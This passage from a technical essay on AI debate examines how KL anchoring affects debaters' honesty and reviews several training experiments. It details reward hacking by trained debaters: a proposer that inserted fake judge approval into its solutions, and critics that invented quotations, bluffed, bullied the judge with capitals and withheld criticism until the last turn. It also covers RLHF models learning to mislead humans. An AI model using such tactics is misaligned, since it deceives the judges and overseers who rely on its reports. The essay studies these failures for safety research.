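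*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that training mostly makes a model succeed more often where it already succeeds, though new behaviour may appear near the edge of what it can do. If the model never produces a right answer, this kind of training has no correct answers to reward.

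These experiments mostly concern solutions that appear at least once in several hundred or a thousand attempts. An unintuitive truth that appears once in a million attempts is far rarer, and a debater would probably find it only after learning something similar on easier questions. Even then, the judge might reject it the few times the debater tries it.

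## What do debaters learn when little holds them near the reference?

Many current training recipes use a weak anchor or none, which leaves a debater free to learn whatever tactics win. In two 2026 studies, debaters trained by reinforcement learning picked up tactics that helped them win whether or not they were right. Some restraint is therefore needed, but whether a KL penalty is the right kind depends on how common each tactic is under the reference model.

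### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

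| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but admits this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

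Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Keeping the gains matters more in practice than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

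The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to Alice's solutions. Slower learning delays the discovery of exploits too, so the judge may have stayed stable partly because the debaters had changed less during training.

Kenton and colleagues call their training algorithm proprietary and disclose no KL penalty in the main text or the appendices. If they used one, it did not constrain Alice much. Without a critic, she learned to insert comments into her solutions as though the judge or Bob had written them. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. If the starting model did it once in 10,000 solutions, the KL penalty for doing it every time would be nearly as large as the reward for a certain win at β = 0.1, but almost zero at β = 0.001.

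### A wrong answer with the judge's approval written in

In one of the published transcripts, an exploit and an ordinary error work together. In the problem being debated, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types from the top when there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch?

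Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. She assumed letter 9 arrives next and the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the other letters before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be typed already, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these over all 128 combinations gives 704.

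In the solution, Alice then described an imagined response to it, in which Bob could find no flaws, the judge found the count simple and correct, and Alice won easily. The real judge accepted 128.

Anchoring Alice to a human-level reference would penalise the examiner's approval she wrote into this solution, because people almost never include such text in a mathematics answer. The argument for 128 reads like an ordinary textbook solution, and the reference may well produce it more often than the argument for 704, so with a strong anchor Alice might stop praising herself and still answer 128.

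The protection also depends on which reference the developer chooses. Much of the imagined commentary reads like private planning that ended up in the visible answer. A model that has learned to reason at length before answering may produce such text more readily than one that imitates human writers, and anchoring to the reasoning model would then penalise that text less.

### The critic learns to bully the judge

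With a critic present, Alice no longer showed these habits late in training, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob often conceded early in training that Alice was right, but rarely did by the end. Some of his critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, and these convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the question's wording, such as whether its numbers should be real or complex, and seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

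One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He learned the same behaviour under both, because he was rewarded in both cases only when the judge ruled against Alice.

In their post on the study, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which Bob demanded that the judge rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no word limit on critiques, Bob wrote much more and won on almost every question, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented the collapse, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

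They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffing. He invented direct quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice had a turn to reply, the judge's verdicts held up better, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies also used capitals and accused Bob of various things. With the normal judge, the extra turn showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

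Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the judge got worse during debate training. Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was a much smaller Llama model in some runs and a copy of the original Qwen model in others. They describe a standard training algorithm and mention no KL penalty.

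The critics learned to attack every proposal harshly, whether or not it was correct. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the proposal correct in the first and denounce it in the second, after the other side's last chance to reply. The judge accepted fewer and fewer correct proposals. The decline was steep with the small judge and slower with the stronger one. The published curves come from a single random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how reliably.

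Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this led the other team to cut the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own task left more room to improve by doing mathematics. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gets no reward for honesty and speaks last, and suggest changes such as simultaneous final statements.

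### Why answers can improve while the judge gets worse

In the study by Wells and colleagues, proposals became more accurate throughout training, even as the judge rejected more of the correct ones. Training responds to differences in reward. A critic that leads the judge to reject nearly everything lowers the reward for right and wrong answers alike, but training still favours right answers as long as their reward stays higher.

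Kenton and colleagues defend Bob's behaviour in much the same way. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. He may lie, since users receive only Alice's first answer and the test is whether his pressure improves it.

The defence is weaker if Alice is anchored. In an example with invented numbers, a correct answer wins 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% while the critic behaves reasonably. When the critic turns harsh, these rates fall to 30% and 10%. An ideally trained proposer with no anchor gives the correct answer in both situations. Suppose, though, that the reference produces the wrong answer 100 times as often as the correct one, and β is 0.05. The anchored proposer then gives the correct answer 97% of the time before the critic turns harsh and 35% afterwards, by the log-odds formula.

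The remaining 20-point gap is enough for an unanchored proposer to learn from, but with the anchor, the correct answer draws level only when the gap reaches 23 points. An anchored proposer therefore depends more on a critic that helps the judge tell right from wrong. A critic that wins without helping the judge can do real damage, even though no user reads its arguments.

### Which tactics would an anchor stop?

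Neither team published how often its starting model used each tactic, so the middle column below is a judgement about how people argue in general.

| Learned tactic | How common among people | Likely effect of a human-level anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the judge's or opponent's comments into a solution | Very rare | Strong restraint |
| Inventing quotations from a text the judge can see | Uncommon | Some restraint |
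| Praising a proposal, then denouncing it in the last turn | Uncommon | Some restraint |
| Writing very long critiques | Varies with the setting | Depends on the reference's usual length |
| Bold type, capitals and insistence | Common online, rare in mathematics | Depends on what the reference imitates |
| Bluffing about an error | Common | Little restraint |
| Quibbling over wording | Common | Little restraint |
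| Skipping steps with a confident tone | Common | Little restraint |

An anchor would probably have worked against the most striking exploit, impersonating the judge, which is the kind of behaviour people fear from strange, inhuman debaters. But Alice did this when she had no opponent, and adding a critic was enough to stop it. Most of the tactics that survived debate training are in the lower half of the table, where the anchor has the least effect.

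Length is a partial exception, because a developer can compare the penalty with a word limit. If the reference writes a critique of more than 500 words once in a hundred times, a critic who always does so incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats, or 0.23 of a win at β = 0.05. That would deter him only if the extra length raised his win rate by less than about 23 percentage points over an ordinary critique. In the runs without limits Bob won almost everything, so his gain may well have been larger. A firm word limit works regardless of how persuasive length is or how often the reference writes long critiques.

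Familiar tactics can also sway human judges. A model of ordinary human writing would often produce the kind of jargon and padding that Liu and colleagues used in their detective-story experiment.

### Familiar manipulation stays cheap

The earlier example with three arguments had a single, very rare judge exploit. Adding a familiar one changes what a strong anchor achieves. Suppose a critic faces a wrong answer and has four possible replies, again with invented numbers:

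| Reply | Reference probability | Win chance |
|---|---|---|
| Generic objection | about 95% | 0.40 |
| Emphatic bluff | 5% | 0.60 |
| Precise rebuttal | 1 in 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Impersonation of the judge | 1 in 100 million | 0.95 |

The one-player formula gives these shares:

| Anchor strength β | Generic objection | Emphatic bluff | Precise rebuttal | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 28% | 0.4% | almost none |
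| 0.05 | 24% | 69% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | almost none | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.01 | almost none | almost none | 0.3% | 99.7% |

At β = 0.05, the anchor suppresses impersonation, but the critic bluffs in more than two-thirds of its replies. The precise rebuttal would win more often than the bluff, but the reference is 500 times less likely to produce it, so it is the most common reply only when β is between about 0.016 and 0.032. A developer watching for bizarre behaviour would see none at 0.05 and might conclude that the setting is good.

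A much stronger anchor would also suppress the bluff. Keeping the bluff below 10% of replies requires a β of about 0.27. The critic then gives the precise rebuttal only about once in 2,400 replies and almost always makes generic objections instead.

The outcome also depends on the judge being able to tell a rebuttal from a bluff. If the two won equally often, then at any β above zero the critic would bluff 500 times as often as he gave the rebuttal. The weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiments and the small Llama judge may have been close to this situation, since neither could resist forceful language.

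An older experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human judges. The researchers started with a model that had learned to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate study that included human debaters, so it resembled the kind of reference considered here. They then trained it to win approval for its answers to questions about long passages, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for people's verdicts. Thirty-five people had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

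The training hardly changed how often the model was right, but people found its mistakes more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Wen and colleagues followed common practice for such training, which usually includes a KL penalty, but they do not state the penalty's strength.

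These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original results can't show how strong the effect is under ordinary training.

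One observation by Wen and colleagues is less vulnerable to the criticism because it concerns the model before this training. The starting model already invented evidence for its answers, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model invented evidence that fitted its claim and defended the same answer throughout.

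An anchor to that starting model would barely penalise inventing evidence, because the model already does it. It would penalise skilled fabrication only to the extent that the model usually fabricates badly. A more polished reference would therefore reduce the penalty on skilled fabrication, as well as on skilled honest argument.

### Truth is harder to learn than persuasion

Bob's tactics might mean that he could not tell good solutions from bad ones, so Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing Alice and training Bob with the correct answers available. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so directly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict was too hard to change.

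If a critic gains little from honest persuasion, even a modest anchor can cancel that gain. Loosening the anchor can't fully solve this, because when the judge is hard to persuade, a truthful critic has little to learn from at any β.

Exploits can also generalise better than skill does, an advantage the formula leaves out. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the ability to please the judge carried over to new questions better than mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while the mathematics differs from one question to the next.

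How widely an argument applies affects how quickly training finds it. Suppose one pass of training covers 10,000 questions with eight attempts at each, or 80,000 attempts in total. An exploit that works on every question and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt has about an 8% chance of appearing during the pass. A sound argument that applies to only one question and has a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt gets only eight chances, so it has about a 0.08% chance of appearing. The exploit is therefore about a hundred times more likely to appear during the pass, even though it is a hundred times less likely in any single attempt at the question where both apply. An anchor can slow the exploit's spread once it has appeared, which is a good reason to have one.

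Anchoring Bob, the critic, too tightly is also risky, because he becomes a copy of the reference and never adapts to Alice. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic. They conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice, although they also cite best-of-n experiments in which optimising the critic added little.

Sometimes a developer wants training to move a debater away from its starting point. In another test, the team instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. Her accuracy began much lower than usual, and in one early solution she revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. Training still raised her accuracy to about the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

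An anchor to the same model with the same instruction would have hindered that recovery. If the reference gave the wrong answer 99 times in 100, and correct answers won 40 percentage points more often, Alice would be right only about 36% of the time with an anchor of 0.1.

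## What have experiments with restrained debaters shown?

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters at several anchor strengths and checked how often they argue for truths that the reference model rarely produces. Other experiments have kept debaters close to a starting distribution in various ways, and they give some evidence that restraint can protect a judge. But they mostly leave out those rare truths, where restraint might do harm.

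### Picking at random from the best options

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted source's options, so it can make no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. It therefore causes, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as the source would, however the developer measures harm. A developer who trusts the source gets this guarantee without knowing which actions are harmful.

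A KL anchor gradually shifts probability towards arguments that win more often, whereas a quantilizer discards every argument below a cutoff and keeps the relative odds of the rest as they were under the reference. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities were one in a million for the truth and one in a hundred for the falsehood. If a quantilizer keeps the top tenth and the falsehood is in it, the falsehood is still 10,000 times as common as the truth.

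If it uses the top millionth instead, and no other argument wins as often as the truth, the falsehood disappears from the output. The truth then makes up 99.9% of the output, compared with 71% under the best KL anchor, and the exploit makes up 0.1%. But finding the top millionth takes at least about a million attempts per question, and at the top billionth the output is entirely the exploit. The right fraction depends on how rare the truth is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

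### Random evidence that favoured the truth

An experiment from August 2026 applied quantilizers to a new version of the pixel game used by Irving and colleagues. Each image had 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, saw four of them. The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen cells, then froze it. In the version without an opponent, an advocate gave an answer about what the image showed and revealed four cells to support it. In the debate version, an opponent chose half of the revealed cells, trying to lower the judge's confidence in the advocate's answer.

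Both players picked at random from their top-ranked cells. The researchers varied how many cells counted as top-ranked, from all of them (a completely random choice) to only the best one. They used pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects, both in their original form and altered to remove simple statistical differences between the classes. The table shows how often the named answer was right.

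| Images | Random cells | Lone advocate, best cells | Two-turn debate, best cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Objects | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Objects, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

In the first column, the advocate names whatever the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. As the lone advocate got better at choosing cells, it found rare sets that misled the judge, and accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed close to the first column's and was at most 2.9 points higher, even at debate's best setting. The researchers think the opponent did little more than keep the advocate away from misleading cells. When they trained the judge on the games it was judging, debate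 no longer had a meaningful advantage over the lone advocate.

For the lone advocate, restraint worked almost exactly as its supporters hope. The closer its choice of cells was to random, the more often it named the right answer. This happened because random evidence usually favoured the truth in these images. Whether a reference model also favours the truth is the point in dispute. The researchers themselves note that random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a question about it, and that readers who saw only those lines might lean towards a wrong answer. In that case, the same restraint would push the advocate towards the wrong answer.

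The experiment also restrained only the advocate's choice of cells. The advocate could name any answer without penalty, so it never had to give up a true answer for being unfamiliar.

It does somewhat support leaving the critic unrestrained. A stronger opponent made the named answer slightly more accurate on nearly all the image sets, even though the cells it chose made the judge's own reading of the image less accurate.

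In another version, both players could name an answer. They often named the same one, so neither had a reason to reveal useful cells. In the two-turn game on digits, a trained judge that saw only the revealed cells was right 58% of the time, about as often as with random cells, although the first player's answer was right 94% of the time. This stalemate resembles the earlier calculation in which both anchored debaters gave the same false answer, except that here the shared answer was usually true.

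### Keeping the best of several attempts

A developer can also restrain a debater by using best-of-n sampling instead of training it. The model writes n arguments, and the developer keeps the one that the judge, or a stand-in for the judge, scores highest. This makes any argument at most n times as likely as it was before selection. An anchor with β = 0.33 has the same cap as best-of-20, so best-of-20 is a tight restraint by this measure.

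Under best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, according to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). That is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 2.0 at n = 20. The true value can be lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and shows examples where the divergence levels off as n grows. For instance, a model with only a few possible outputs soon gives the best one every time, so further samples change nothing.

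*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested best-of-16 debaters, which are at most 1.8 nats from the original model. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, though a tool confirmed whether quotations from the story were genuine. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% when they saw no arguments, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate. When a single adviser had no opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate, because optimisation helped the adviser more when it was arguing for the wrong answer.

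The experiment assigned one debater to each answer, so one always argued for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues also read the debates that human judges got wrong. The most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually one that relied on poorly chosen quotations. This could have happened because a better argument existed but was too rare to appear among 16 attempts, or because the model wasn't good at finding quotations.

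Choosing from only a few attempts at each argument may not change accuracy much. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models try to settle a disagreement instead of winning. Accuracy on 126 questions was 67.5% with one attempt per argument. With the best of four, it was 70.6% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for Claude. Best-of-4 can shift a model's output distribution by at most 0.64 nats, so these results are little guide to the effects of stronger optimisation.

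### A critic that found a counterexample

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, used best-of-n in 2026 as a cheap substitute for reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its private reasoning switched off, proposed, criticised and defended solutions, and a weaker open model judged whether each solution was right. The 28 main questions came from programming contests, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to be proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500.

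Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the drop. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and ARC but hurt on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference to average accuracy, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

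A follow-up comment suggests why ordinary critics did so well. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A critic anchored to its reference might therefore be good enough on many questions. However, Kenton and colleagues found that debate against a fixed critic was no better than training with no critic, though their proposer had moved much further from its starting point than best-of-20 allows.

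Results also varied by question. Selecting stronger critiques did improve accuracy on five of the ten programming questions, because these critiques more often contained a worked counterexample. One question asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of M points each, starting from the centre. A proposed program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong but fits the sample case.

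One critique tested the formula on two arms of one point each. It calculated an average of 6 steps, matching the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4 steps for the same case, and the judge's figure fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because the walker takes one step out and one step back, then needs three more on average to reach the other arm. The second critique was right that the formula fails, and it won even though its own arithmetic was also wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's score favours those that contain a convincing calculation, whether or not it is correct.

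### Why best-of-n cannot find a lost truth

Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% and at most 60%), so wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at most seven to one in the sample. At β = 0.05, a win gap of 10 points would offset that ratio. The group found broadly the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on 30 questions that the model had solved at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. For a question solved only once in 50 attempts, a win gap of 20 points would be enough.

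A truth with a reference probability of one in a million has a one-in-20,000 chance of appearing among 50 solutions. The model would need to write about 693,000 solutions to the same question to have an even chance of producing it at least once. That would cost about $6,600 at the study's average price per call, not counting critiques. If the truth never appears, the experiment can't show whether it would have won the debate.

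Best-of-n misses rare judge exploits for the same reason. As Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, it also treats each question separately, so it can't show a debater learning a trick on one question and using it on the next. It therefore doesn't show much of the harm that a loose anchor allows, or the harm that a tight anchor causes.

### Training with a reference built in

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) came closer to an anchored debater in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate debate transcripts, some from human debaters and some from GPT-4. They then trained it to win debates about short stories, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability of the better speech in each pair while keeping the model close to a reference model.

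In their variant, the reward is the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer, and a constant γ scales it. If training fits the comparisons perfectly, the difference in log-probability between two speeches differs from the reference model's by γ/β times the difference in their rewards. This is the formula for the best mix with an anchor strength of β/γ, so a β from such a run means little without its γ. The formula ignores a small extra term in the variant that favours the winning speech.

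After the debaters were trained, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge showed no such benefit. So a debater that starts by imitating human debating, and stays tied to a reference, can still improve on its starting point. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an anchored debater is more truthful than its reference whenever the truth wins more often.

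The study does not show how the anchor affects arguments for unfamiliar truths. The debaters defended assigned answers, and each training pair contained two speeches for the same side, so training never compared a true claim with a false one. The main comparison is also between stages of training rather than anchor strengths.

### A debater that hardly moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one model, the prover, with GRPO and an explicit KL penalty towards its base model. In the format they tested, the prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and another model, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of them to split further, and the process repeats until a stronger model checks the last claim. Both models started from a Llama model with one billion parameters and worked on questions about passages several thousand words long.

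The prover barely changed. Its KL divergence from the base model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6 with no clear improvement. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

The KL penalty alone is unlikely to explain why the debater barely moved from the reference model. KL divergence is at its minimum when the two models agree, so the first small steps away from the reference add almost nothing to the penalty. If the rewards had clearly favoured some change, the debater should have begun to move.

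How far it would then go depends on β. When arguments differ only slightly in how often they win, the KL divergence of the best mix from the reference is about s²/(2β²), where s is the standard deviation of the win chances under the reference. With s = 0.1, this is about half a nat at β = 0.1 but only 0.005 nats at β = 1, which would look flat on most graphs. Guan and Hou report no value for β and no run without the penalty, so their results could reflect either a very strong anchor or a weak training signal.

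Their other observations suggest a weak signal. The stronger model's checks were noisy, and rewards were only weakly related to correctness. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half throughout. The prover also received only 20 updates over 100 iterations, one every five.

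Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, though they list model size and shallow debates among their limitations. The experiment shows that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee learning in practice. But an experiment can test whether anchoring favours falsehoods only if the debater sometimes produces a sound argument and the judge sometimes recognises it. A one-billion-parameter model that struggles to break a claim into relevant parts is unlikely to produce sound arguments about long passages.

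### When the anchor supplies the truth

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a cooperative game in which anchoring is clearly useful. A generator receives a secret instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer, and a discriminator sees the answer and guesses the instruction. Both score a point if the guess is right.

That reward does not favour the truth. If the players are asked where Barack Obama was born, they can score perfectly by both treating "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one. The researchers therefore added a penalty, with a strength of 0.1, for departing from the language model's initial beliefs. This anchor gives the players a reason to prefer Honolulu if the model already leans that way, but the game would tend to reinforce the mistake if the model leaned towards Nairobi.

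The method often improved accuracy. The table compares its accuracy on a 13-billion-parameter model with that of the model's ordinary ranking of the answers, the same model acting as a discriminator, and a rescaled ranking described below.

| Benchmark | Ordinary ranking | Discriminator alone | Rescaled ranking | Consensus game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science) | 51.9% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
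| RACE High (reading) | 47.9% | 55.1% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpfulness and honesty) | 60.2% | 69.2% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

The rescaled ranking explains most of the gain on the first two benchmarks. It takes an answer's probability when the model is asked for a correct answer and divides it by the sum of that probability and the answer's probability when the model is asked for an incorrect one. An answer that the model gives often in both cases gets little credit for being common. Suppose the model gives a falsehood 90% of the time under either instruction, and gives the truth 0.2% of the time when asked for a correct answer and 0.1% when asked for an incorrect one. The falsehood scores 0.50 and the truth scores 0.67, even though the truth is 450 times rarer when the model is asked for a correct answer.

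The consensus game starts from these rescaled beliefs and uses them as its anchor, rather than how often people make an argument. Its success is therefore not evidence that anchoring to raw frequency helps.

The results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, are also less impressive. The larger model's score rose from 33.1% with its ordinary answers to 39.8% with the better version of the game, but the discriminator alone reached 39.1%, and that gap is well within the variation between runs. On HHH, the game with its default anchors did worse than the discriminator alone. Loosening the generator's anchor tenfold and tightening the discriminator's tenfold raised accuracy from 61.1% to 70.6%, so the two players may need anchors of very different strengths.

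The comparison does not include the same game without an anchor. A debate also differs from the consensus game because its judge can supply information about which answer is true. The less the judge supplies, the more a debate resembles the consensus game and the more its result depends on what the reference already favours.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would sort questions by how often the reference argues soundly for the true answer, train debaters at several values of β, and measure honesty separately in each group. The log-odds formula predicts what it should find. Suppose the truth wins 20 percentage points more often than its rival falsehood against a fixed critic. Of the debater's arguments for one or the other, the share that support the truth should be:

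| Falsehood's reference probability compared with the truth's | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10 times higher | 42% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100 times higher | 7% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.7% | 44% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 times higher | 0.07% | 7% | almost 100% |

If the claim is right, the top and bottom rows should differ by about 90 percentage points at β = 0.1 and β = 0.03, but hardly at all at β = 0.01. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error of each share is at most about 5 percentage points, so a 90-point difference would be easy to detect. A run with β = 0 would show how much dishonesty remains when only the starting model favours the familiar argument.

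Sorting the questions is expensive but possible. If the reference makes the sound argument once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will contain about ten examples, enough to estimate its frequency to within about a third. At Arcadia Alignment's average price, those 10,000 attempts cost about $95 per question. Lean proofs would be useful because a proof that passes the computer's check is sound, whereas a correct numerical answer may come from bad reasoning. Altered puzzles, like the riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, could supply questions that the reference rarely answers correctly.

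Wrong answer keys are a bigger danger here than usual. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated accuracy labels were often wrong, and its researchers dropped several datasets because of poor answer quality. A capable model rarely gives a wrong answer that the key lists as correct, so miskeyed questions end up in the group where the true answer seems rare. If 1% of all questions have a rare true answer and another 1% have a wrong key, about half of that group will have wrong keys. Debaters who answer the miskeyed questions correctly would then count as dishonest, which would make the anchor look worse than it is.

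The groups may also differ in how well the debaters argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending positions they already believed. If the reference model believes the falsehood, it may defend the truth badly, so rare truths would also tend to have smaller win gaps. Before training, the researchers should therefore assign debaters to both answers, measure how often each wins, and compare groups with similar win gaps. They should separately analyse questions on which the judge prefers the falsehood, since a weaker anchor would not help there.

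Slow discovery of sound arguments could still be mistaken for an effect of the anchor. To tell the two apart, the researchers could run each setting twice, starting once from the reference and once from a copy that has briefly practised the rare sound arguments, and measure the KL penalty from the original reference both times. The best mix does not depend on where training starts, so the formula predicts that a strong anchor will pull the practised debater back towards the falsehood. If that debater instead stays honest at β = 0.1 while the other never becomes honest, the problem is finding the argument, and weakening the anchor would do little to solve it.

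Experimenters should also record judge exploits in the same runs, because a fall in honesty at low β may come from those exploits rather than from plausible falsehoods. In some runs, they should anchor the proposer but not the critic, because an anchored critic that misses a rare rebuttal can make lying the better strategy even for an unanchored proposer.

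## Which debate rules help a true but unintuitive argument?

A developer who keeps an anchor can still change the rules of the debate. By the log-odds formula, a rule can help the truth by making the true argument more likely under the reference model, or by widening its win gap over the falsehood. A rule that does as much for the falsehood achieves nothing. If a rule multiplies the truth's reference probability by m and the falsehood's by n, and adds d to the win gap, the log-odds of truth rise by

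ln( m / n ) + d / β.

A tenfold change in reference probability has the same effect as a 23-point gap in win rate at β = 0.1, but only a 2.3-point gap at β = 0.01, so helping the judge matters more when the anchor is weak. Nobody appears to have tested these rules on anchored debaters, so the effects on the anchor described below are derived from theory.

### Questions that make a step likely

By the chain rule of probability, the probability that the reference model makes a whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a debater that always makes the argument incurs a penalty for how unlikely each step is. Suppose the first step in the random-host puzzle is to leave out the games in which the host reveals the car, and the reference model takes this step once in 100,000 attempts. The second step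 is to count the remaining games, which the reference model then does one time in ten. The penalties for the two steps are 11.5 and 2.3 nats, or 13.8 in total.

Spreading the argument's steps over two turns does not reduce the penalty, because the same probabilities still multiply. A question from the judge can reduce it, because the question becomes part of the text that both the debater and the reference model see, and the debater is not penalised for it. If the judge asks "Which games does the description rule out?", the reference model might take the first step one time in ten. The penalty for the argument would then fall to 4.6 nats, provided that the developer computes the reference probabilities with the question included.

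The benefit also depends on how much the question raises the reference probability of the falsehood. If the familiar two-thirds argument has a reference probability of one in a hundred with or without the question, the question reduces the win gap that the truth needs at β = 0.1 from 92 points to zero. If the question also makes the familiar argument ten times more likely, the truth needs a gap of 23 points.

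But someone has to think of the question. A weaker judge often won't, and the opponent has no reason to ask a question that helps the other side. A debater also gains nothing by posing the question to itself, because the probability the reference model gives the argument already includes every way the model could reach it.

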